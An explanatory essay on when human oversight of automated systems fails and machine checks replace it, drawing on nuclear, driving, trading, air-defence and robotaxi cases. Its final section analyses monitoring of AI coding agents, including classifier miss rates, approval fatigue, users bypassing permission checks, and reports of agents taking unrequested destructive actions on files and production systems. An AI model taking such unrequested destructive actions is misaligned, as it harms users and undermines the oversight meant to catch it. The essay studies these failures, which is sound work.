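# When human oversight of autonomous AI is not enough and machine redundancy takes its place

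## The human check, the machine fallback and the argument that links them

Human oversight of an automated system means that at least one person supervises it and usually has the authority to change what it does. Machine redundancy means giving a system more than one way to perform a function, so that one failure does not cause harm. Engineers use both as safeguards, and in many systems they rely first on a person, who approves or stops the actions the software proposes. This works badly when decisions come too fast, too often or too many at once, and designers then turn to backup machines, automatic monitors and safe stops. How well these can replace a person depends on what the person was contributing.

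A driverless car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres in one second. If a pedestrian steps out close in front of it, the car has to start braking within that second, which is too little time for a passenger to read a prompt and approve the braking. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, puts airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and defensive weapons in the same class. They leave no time for a person to intervene, so their safety has to come from careful design, extensive testing and monitoring of the devices in use.

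By contrast, when a program suggests a classification for a mammogram, a radiologist reviews the images before anyone tells the patient. Shneiderman notes that in medicine there may be time to think about a recommendation, ask a colleague or look further into it. But time does not guarantee a good check. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy dropped significantly. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

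### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, like the radiologist, the system acts only after a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, like the car's passenger at the moment of braking, no person can affect the individual decision before it takes effect.

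The vocabulary is older than modern AI. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds it in a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The three-way version, with humans in, on or out of the loop, appears in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which applies it to robotic weapons. Some writers add a position "over the loop" for people who set a system's objectives and review its results in aggregate but take no part in individual decisions. This arrangement can handle large numbers of decisions but, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), people discover harm to individuals late.

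Approval and veto rules differ in what happens when the person does nothing. A person who is asleep, busy or cut off blocks the action under an approval rule and lets it through under a veto rule. The two rules are adjacent on the ten-level scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, which Shneiderman reproduces. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a restricted time to veto before it acts. When the person is absent, an approval rule is hazardous if inaction is the danger, as with the car, and a veto rule is hazardous if the action itself does damage that nobody can undo.

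A veto also works only if the window for using it is long enough for a person to notice the problem and respond. Human Rights Watch applied this reasoning to weapons. It counted a robot as fully autonomous, even with an operator on the loop, if the operator's supervision was so limited that the robot was in effect acting alone.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, apply the distinction to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task by taking their own actions, such as browsing the web or running code. They describe five roles for the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The observer has little more than an emergency off switch. They also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, so growing capability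 does not by itself remove humans from the loop.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the Defense Department should stop using the loop labels altogether, and two of his objections matter well beyond weapons. One is that a label means nothing until the speaker names the decision it applies to. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the decision is how to drive the car, the driver is in the loop, because the driver steers and can switch the system off. If the decision is how fast to go and how much distance to keep, the same driver is only on the loop. Likewise, a passenger may have approved the driverless car's journey and an engineer may have approved its software, but neither had any say in the braking.

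DiNapoli also objects that the labels show when a person could act, but not whether that person's presence does any good. A radiologist who studies every scan and one who just clicks "confirm" are equally in the loop.

### When a human check works

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed answer to that question. The team, which covers psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, starts from the view that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk. They argue that a person does this reliably only when four conditions hold.

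- **Causal power.** The person can change the system or its effects. For a factory robot that may take a stop button; for software that rates university applicants, it may be enough that the admissions committee can disregard the rating. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option" and counts for nothing.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
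- **Self-control.** The person can choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can destroy this, and so can tedium. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching over a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk. A racist supervisor of an admissions system could have all the power, knowledge and self-control the job needs and use them to do harm.

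Time is not on the list because it affects oversight through the other conditions. A few seconds' warning may be too little to understand the situation, which weakens epistemic access. An override that stays open for a split second may close before anyone can press it, leaving them without causal power. But Sterz and colleagues would still count a worker who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot injures a colleague, as exercising effective oversight. Whether there is enough time depends on the particular act that would prevent the harm.

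Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They count a person as effective if that person is effective enough for the setting, but deliberately leave open how much is enough. That is reasonable for a general definition but awkward for a designer, who has to set that threshold before deciding whether to keep or remove the person.

The EDPS adopts the four conditions but distinguishes two words that Sterz and colleagues use as synonyms. It calls oversight "meaningful" when the person takes an active part that improves the system's decisions and has the standing to monitor the system in substance. It calls oversight "effective" when that involvement tangibly improves outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm. The definitions overlap, since both mention better decisions, but the first mainly concerns the person's role and the second the result. The EDPS contrasts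 both with oversight that is a procedural formality or a symbolic gesture.

Its examples show how formal oversight comes about. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisors had the authority to overrule it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments, staff were formally responsible for validating the automated debt notices. Many passed them through without proper review because management rewarded volume. Both checks failed because employers kept the human reviewers but removed the conditions they needed to do the job, not because decisions had to be made in a split second.

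### Fallback and redundancy

A fallback is the person or system that takes over when the main system fails or reaches its limits. In a car, it might be the driver or a second computer that stops the vehicle. Redundancy is the wider idea of having more than one way to perform a function, such as duplicate sensors or separate programs that check the main one.

People can supply redundancy too. Under the "four-eyes principle", which the EDPS recommends for critical decisions, a second person reviews the first person's judgement, or the two judge independently. A radiologist who checks an AI's reading provides similar redundancy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as one safety layer in a larger risk management system, because human oversight cannot deal with every risk. Once a designer thinks of the person as a layer, replacing that layer with another machine looks like an ordinary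 engineering choice.

The Boeing 737 MAX lacked both kinds of protection. Its MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, and it relied on a single sensor, with no backup, to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The pilots should have been the fallback, but according to Shneiderman the designers believed the system could not fail, left it out of the user manual and did not train pilots to switch to manual control. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. A second sensor and better pilot training would have addressed different weaknesses, and it is not obvious that either would have made the other unnecessary.

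### The argument for replacing the person

The case for relying on machines where people cannot keep up has four premises:

1. A human check reduces risk only if the person has time, information, attention and power.
2. Some systems deny the person at least one of these.
3. Machines can be arranged to reach the reliability needed.
4. Reliability was all that the human check supplied.

If all four hold, redundancy can replace the person in those systems. This means only that replacement is possible, not that it is wise, and the conclusion does not apply to systems in which the human check still works.

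The premise about what a person needs is the least controversial. It restates most of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. It leaves out intentions, but this doesn't weaken it, because the four things are meant only to be necessary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a similar list: reviewers must have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, permission to step in and some way to change what happens. It concludes that without these, approval is mostly a formality.

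The claim that some systems don't give people what they need to oversee them is also well supported. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that "having a 'human in the loop' is often impractical". The report, a survey of the evidence with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives three reasons: decisions sometimes come too quickly, as in chat applications with millions of users; human bias and error can compound the risk; and people tend to trust AI systems more than they should. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further for AI agents, holding that approving each action becomes impossible as the chains of actions grow longer and more complex.

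*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, traces the problem to the economics of automation. Organisations buy general-purpose AI to save skilled people's time and attention, but seriously checking its analysis uses up the same time and attention. This argument is strongest where checking an answer takes about as much work as producing it, and weaker where a person can quickly judge whether a result makes sense in context, which the paper accepts is often possible with narrower tools.

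But designers or managers could sometimes restore a missing condition. Poland's employment services, for example, could have hired more advisors and let them disagree with the algorithm. The Singapore Consensus proposes keeping people in the loop at chosen points, set according to how risky and how reversible an action is. Shneiderman objects to the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. He argues that good design can often deliver a high level of both, though he makes an exception for devices that must act at once. Being unable to check everything is therefore a reason to replace the human check only where nobody can reasonably repair it, which is clearly the case for emergency braking but not for a job centre.

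The premise that the machine is reliable needs its own evidence, because a person's slowness doesn't make the machine any better. A backup helps only if it does not fail along with the system it backs up. Bengio and colleagues define "defence-in-depth" as several layers of *independent* safeguards, and that independence is hard to achieve. The EDPS warns of the opposite mistake, in which an organisation keeps a person as a safety net to justify deploying a poor algorithm. Whether the backup is a person or a machine, someone has to show how often the whole arrangement fails.

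The claim that the human check supplied only reliability has to be about a working check, since a failed one supplies no reliability to replace. A working check may do more than reduce errors. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) also describe human control as a way to trace a system's behaviour back to people who can answer for it. For Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are the conditions of moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. An overseer who lacks any of the three is not morally responsible for preventing the harm, whatever the job description says, so removing that person removes no responsibility. Adding machines does not create any either. A third sensor makes the car more likely to brake, but someone still had to decide that the car could use that road, and someone has to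 answer for it if the car does not stop.

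## Decisions that leave no time for a person

A person can act as a safeguard only if the time available is longer than the time required. The time available, or time budget, runs from the first usable warning to the last moment when action can still prevent harm. The time required is how long the person takes to notice the warning, understand it, decide on a response and carry it out.

Both quantities vary. A fire can spread faster than engineers expected, and some crews and drivers respond more slowly than others. If a designer allows only the average time people need, many of them will be too late, so the design has to allow for a slow person facing a fast-moving event.

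### Crediting an operator in a nuclear plant

Nuclear regulators have used this test for decades. A reactor's safety analysis often assumes that operators will take an action, such as starting a pump, within a certain time after an accident begins. If the regulator "credits" the action, the plant can count it as a safeguard.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defined available time and required time for plant fires in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007). Available time starts with the cue for the action and ends when the consequences arrive. Required time includes diagnosis, fetching equipment, walking to the valve, turning it and checking that it worked. The NRC considers an action feasible even if a crew succeeds in only one attempt out of three, but reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high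 success rate. Reliable actions need extra time because a real fire brings smoke, noise, locked doors and stiff handwheels that a rehearsal may leave out.

NRC (2016) guidance turns this into a general procedure. Engineers calculate the time available from the physics of the plant. They estimate the time required by splitting the action into small tasks, such as acknowledging an alarm or selecting a procedure, and they may count only instruments that would still work during the accident. They then add a margin, which can be the longest time operators would need to recover from any single plausible mistake. Crews then perform the action on a simulator, and every crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available.

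Suppose an accident leaves 40 minutes, the action takes 12 and the worst single mistake would add 8. The total of 20 minutes is less than 40, so the action passes. But the gap between 40 and 12 is 28 minutes, and NRC staff look more closely at any action with a gap below 30. If the same accident left 15 minutes, the action would fail, even though a typical crew would finish with 3 minutes to spare. Under the guidance, the designer should consider automation when no manual strategy can pass.

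An industry standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, offered a quicker way to choose between relying on operators and relying on automatic protection. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, its 1984 edition gave designers simple timing rules for making that choice early. The 1994 edition, as the standards catalogue GlobalSpec describes it, set minimum intervals that a design had to provide before it could take credit for an operator's action. These intervals were deliberately longer than operators should need.

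The NRC has been wary of those intervals. In 1995 its staff proposed using the standard to settle a long-running question about when to automate operator actions, but an NRC advisory committee objected that the technical basis for the standard was not available for review. The 2016 guidance accepts the standard's way of breaking an action into tasks but warns that the intervals were validated on analogue controls, so they may be wrong for digital control rooms. The standard's current edition, which the American Nuclear Society reaffirmed in 2024, covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time that manual actions need.

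A 1982 analysis of the long-running question, which the NRC called *Item B-17*, shows why regulators found automation attractive. It assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early period of an accident and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. The analysts called the uncertainties in these assumptions very large. In 2000 the NRC closed the question without ordering more automation, because it judged that better training, plant-specific simulators and clearer emergency procedures had dealt with the concern. When a plant leaves operators minutes or hours to act, improving their performance can be an alternative to automating their work.

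The warning also has to keep working when the system fails. Under the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), operators can serve as the backup for a digital control system only if their displays and controls are unlikely to fail from the same cause as the system. Otherwise they might see no warning, and the time allowed for their response would never start.

### Drivers taking over from automation

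Some cars drive themselves under limited conditions and give the driver seconds to take over when they meet something they cannot handle, such as missing lane markings or a stationary vehicle. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to respond, measured from the warning or hazard to the first braking, steering or button press. The 520 group averages, from 4,556 participants, had a mean of 2.72 seconds (standard deviation 1.45) and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry.

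These are group averages, so they don't show how slow the slowest individuals are. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject and includes one experiment that recorded times from 1.4 to 6.7 seconds. The upper figure is a reasonable estimate of the response time of a slow driver who does eventually respond.

A car at 130 kilometres an hour covers 36 metres a second. It travels 98 metres during the mean take-over time, and 242 metres during the slow one, before the driver begins to act. Firm braking, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 93 metres to stop the car.

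| Who responds | Delay (seconds) | Distance before braking (metres) | Distance to a standstill (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car, with no delay | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| Driver, mean for urgent situations | 2.25 | 81 | 174 |
| Driver, overall mean | 2.72 | 98 | 191 |
| Driver, mean with a handheld device | 3.61 | 130 | 223 |
| Slow driver | 6.7 | 242 | 335 |

If the car's sensors first detect a stationary obstacle 150 metres ahead, automatic braking can stop the car in time, but an average driver cannot. A better alarm would help only a little. If the obstacle is first detected between 93 and 191 metres ahead, only automatic braking can stop an average driver's car in time, although the driver might still be able to steer around the obstacle.

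When Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiments, holding a device added 1.33 seconds to the take-over time on average, or another 48 metres at this speed. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations, with group averages of 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Zhang and colleagues think this is partly a matter of motivation. Drivers who have time use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat, so a long take-over time does not prove that they could not have responded faster. Fast responses were not necessarily safe, because some involved violent braking or steering.

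The averages may understate how long drivers take to respond. Participants were about a second faster the second time they took over, and most of the studies tested people repeatedly. The averages also exclude drivers who never reacted. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, but drivers are not always slower in real cars. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs that four manufacturers had reported. But Zhang and colleagues warn against using their own results to set a safe time budget, because crashes come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

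Liang and colleagues found that the time budgets in the literature for a driver to take over range from 5 to 15 seconds, and 7 seconds is a common choice. Driving researchers usually count up to the collision or the system's limit, so the budget includes the time needed to brake. With 7 seconds at 130 kilometres an hour, the obstacle is 253 metres away, and a driver who can only brake has to start within 4.4 seconds to stop in time. The average driver does, but the slow driver starts braking 11 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 122 kilometres an hour.

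Liang and colleagues propose setting the budget to the driver's predicted take-over time plus a buffer, which serves the same purpose as the NRC's margin. In the studies they compared, the take-over took 2.65 seconds on average and the suggested budgets left a further 6 seconds. They don't recommend making the buffer as long as possible, because drivers may mistake a request that comes too early for a false alarm, and outcomes get worse again. They would rather have the car adjust the budget to the driver and the road, so before making a request it must predict how long that driver will take. The car also needs a fallback for when the prediction is wrong, and the UN driving regulation requires it to stop by itself if the driver does not respond.

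### Whether waiting is harmless

Even when a person has enough time to decide, a designer has to ask what happens while that person is thinking and what happens if no answer comes.

Requiring human approval works when a system is safe while paused. If a bank holds a suspicious transfer until the morning, or an AI agent waits for permission before deleting files, a slow reviewer usually causes little more than inconvenience. By making the system wait, the designer gives the reviewer more time to decide.

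Waiting for a person doesn't work where delay itself does harm, as when a car must brake. A veto rule with a waiting period also causes a delay, though one of fixed length. Letting the system act at once and having a person stop it afterwards avoids the delay. That may be good enough for a pump that somebody can switch off again, but not for an airbag, which can't be undone once it has inflated.

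Whether waiting is harmful also usually depends on where the system stops, what is happening around it and how many other systems are waiting too.

### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012 the US stock-trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, an average of about $170,000 a second. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders to the market because it did not register when customers' orders had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, it made about 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

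Nobody could have approved those trades individually. But an automatic check that refuses doubtful orders suits this problem well, because a blocked order usually means only a missed trade or a worse price. A US rule that took effect in 2011, a year before the loss, requires brokers to run such checks before orders reach the market. People still set the credit and capital limits in advance, and the checks must reject orders that would exceed them or whose price or size suggests a mistake.

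Knight relied heavily on staff to watch its positions after the trades had happened, using a system that raised no automatic alerts. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. By the end, the firm had built up positions worth about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate, the account would have passed its limit within the first second.

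Knight's staff had forty-five minutes to turn the system off, but they had to work out what was wrong while the losses mounted. They made things worse when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old code there as well. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. An automatic limit could have refused further orders without anyone having to diagnose the fault.

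### Patriot, 2003

Air defence is harder because both waiting and firing can kill people. The US Patriot system uses radar to detect incoming missiles and aircraft, and fires missiles to destroy them. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, the system also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

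In the Tornado's case, a human check did take place. A British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and that the aircraft did not respond to the battery's electronic request for identification. The battery's crew believed they were the target and had about a minute to decide. That was enough time to press a button but not to find independent evidence, especially because the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given the crew a wider picture of the airspace.

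The board also thought that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would therefore have been harmless, but the crew couldn't know that. If the track had been a real missile, a delay might have killed them. The harmless-waiting test has to be based on what people can know at the time, and by that standard the crew had no safe option.

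The shootdown of the F/A-18 came closer to happening without a human decision. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that the commander saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile and ordered the crew to ready the launchers, but did not order them to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so its missiles launched. Whether commanders should be free to use such a mode is a matter for the rules on weapons.

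The right level of automation for Patriot seems to depend on the threat. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, there were few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force wanted more operator involvement. This seems right when the sky is full of friendly aircraft and a false alarm is the more likely danger, but it would not give operators more time during a mass attack.

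### Waymo, 2025

Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before they proceed. This fallback looks safe for a single car. But on 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

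The Voice of San Francisco reported that Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, testified that the cars handled the early part of the blackout without many problems. As the cars met more dark junctions into the evening, their requests increasingly overloaded the system.

Suppose ten workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request from a car, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 15 requests arrive each minute, cars wait only briefly. If 30 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a minute and reaches 200 after 20 minutes. A new request then waits ten minutes for an answer that still takes 30 seconds to give. The time required therefore has to include the wait in the queue, which a company won't detect if it tests its workers on one car at a time.

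The stops also caused harm. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. A video at a city hearing showed fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one wait lasted 53 minutes. According to the county transport agency, SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on that line. The same overload therefore slowed responses both to the cars' requests for help and to the city's calls to get them moved.

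How much this affected emergency services is less clear. A Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In a filing to the same regulator, San Francisco counted three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, but said its records could not give a comprehensive view. The two accounts are compatible, but neither establishes how much delay the cars caused.

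Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That fits the evidence, since having a car stop and request help is a sensible rule when one car has trouble, but not when a single event affects many cars at once. Some of the robotaxis were also blocking one another, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. Even if a remote worker approved a car's next move, the car might have nowhere to go, so somebody had to free the cars in the right order.

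Waymo eventually suspended the service and had its cars pull over and park, which is better than having them wait in a junction. It has also begun giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It describes the confirmation checks as a precaution from its early deployment that it is now adapting to a larger fleet. In practice, this means the cars make more of these crossings without a person's confirmation. That should shorten the queue, but whether it is safe depends on how often the remote workers had been correcting the cars and how often they had just agreed with them. Waymo's account of the outage does not include either figure.

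## People who have time to check but miss the error

A reviewer can miss an error even with minutes to spare and a working stop button. Researchers attribute this to loss of vigilance, automation bias and approval fatigue. The distinction matters because a remedy for one can make another worse.

### How attention and judgement fail

People become less vigilant when they watch for something that rarely happens. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) drew on laboratory studies from 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch for more than about half an hour a display on which very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the basic work of spotting rare faults, although someone must then notice when the alarm itself has failed. Factories often made operators keep a log to force them to look, but people can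 copy out figures without taking them in.

Automation bias, which misled the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, is a fault of judgement that can affect people who are wide awake, so a rest break would do little to prevent it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems that the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts without cross-checking. Their error rate was about 55% even when they had the information needed to catch the mistake.

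Approval fatigue comes from too many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI assistants, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than trust.

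A designer who asks a bored human monitor for more confirmations may relieve the boredom but cause approval fatigue. Cutting confirmations to reduce the fatigue risks making the monitor bored again.

### The skills that automation takes away

Bainbridge also described a problem that would remain even if people paid perfect attention. An operator who takes over when automation fails has to control the process by hand, and manual skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced after months of monitoring. The operator also has to diagnose the fault, which depends on knowledge that people recall easily only if they use it often.

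The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone summoned by an alarm hasn't had that preparation, even though something has probably gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual.

Better automation gives the operator less practice. Bainbridge thought that the most successful systems might require the most spending on training, because they seldom need a person to intervene. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator.

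She also saw a problem with asking a person to check a computer that the designer had installed because it made better decisions. If the computer works faster and weighs more factors than a person can, nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge accepted that automation should sometimes replace the person. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever the expense, and if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to this tradition, argues that the variability of human performance, which safety specialists tend to treat as a liability, is an asset on which most of their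 own remedies depend. That is a reason for caution about replacing people, since a person who sometimes misses an alarm may also be the one who improvises when the procedure does not fit.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

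The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. It published the timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
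| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
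| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 63 kilometres an hour. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to deal with a real emergency during that second, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. If the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent a collision, the car would not brake that hard to soften the impact.

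Phone records show that the operator was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The take-over experiments suggest that an average driver might have responded in time, but with little margin.

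The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means watching an automated system too little because it seldom fails. It cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when they are rare.

This explanation only partly fits. The streaming began a few minutes before the car reached the public road, so she did not start out attentive and then drift. But she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's test cars had covered it about 50,000 times. Such experience could well persuade someone that watching was unnecessary. Uber had reason to expect this behaviour, because it had found 18 operators breaking its ban on phones over the preceding year.

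Uber could have made the human check stronger. About five months earlier, it had stopped putting a second operator in each car, and its supervisors rarely watched the video from the driver-facing camera.

Uber could also have kept a machine backup. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The Volvo braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic, but the braking would not have depended on anyone's attention.

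After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attentiveness in real time, and solved the interference problem so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay on.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

The Tempe operator was breaking the rules, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, tested people who were doing what their employer had asked. Its coding agent, Claude Code, writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent by default asked the user before every file change and command. In the newer auto mode, a classifier checks each action instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

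Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks through a research vendor and approved or rejected the agent's requests. Partway through each session, researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

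The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers rejected 6 that the classifier had allowed. These counts are enough to work out every combination of tester and classifier decisions.

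| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone missed 116 dangerous commands, or 11.0%. If each command had needed approval from both the classifier and the tester, 110 would still have gone through, or 10.4%. Adding the tester would therefore have stopped about six more of every thousand dangerous commands, while interrupting the user for every routine action. For the tester working alone, adding the classifier would have cut the miss rate from 86.4% to 10.4%.

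Testers were also less effective where the classifier failed, rejecting only 5.2% of the commands it allowed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If the testers and the classifier had erred independently, about 100 commands would have passed both checks instead of 110. AI models that check one another can also share errors.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. They knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for a change to it. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands its classifier blocked in this experiment.

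Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using an AI model to grade the harm. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was as serious as damage to a live production system, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These sessions are closer to ordinary work, but users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier jobs.

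In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. They aren't necessarily being careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task. Some of those rejections will be about taste or priorities rather than errors, but they show that people using the same product do sometimes disagree with Claude.

One likely reason people miss errors is that they are often shown raw commands, which are harder to judge than plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed how agents ask for approval and found that the most common format, a raw command on a single line, is the least informative. Abstract plans and displays of proposed file changes are the most informative. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves whatever the script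 contains. That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not made the effect clear.

Many users have given up on manual approval. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Without a classifier, those users would often have no check at all.

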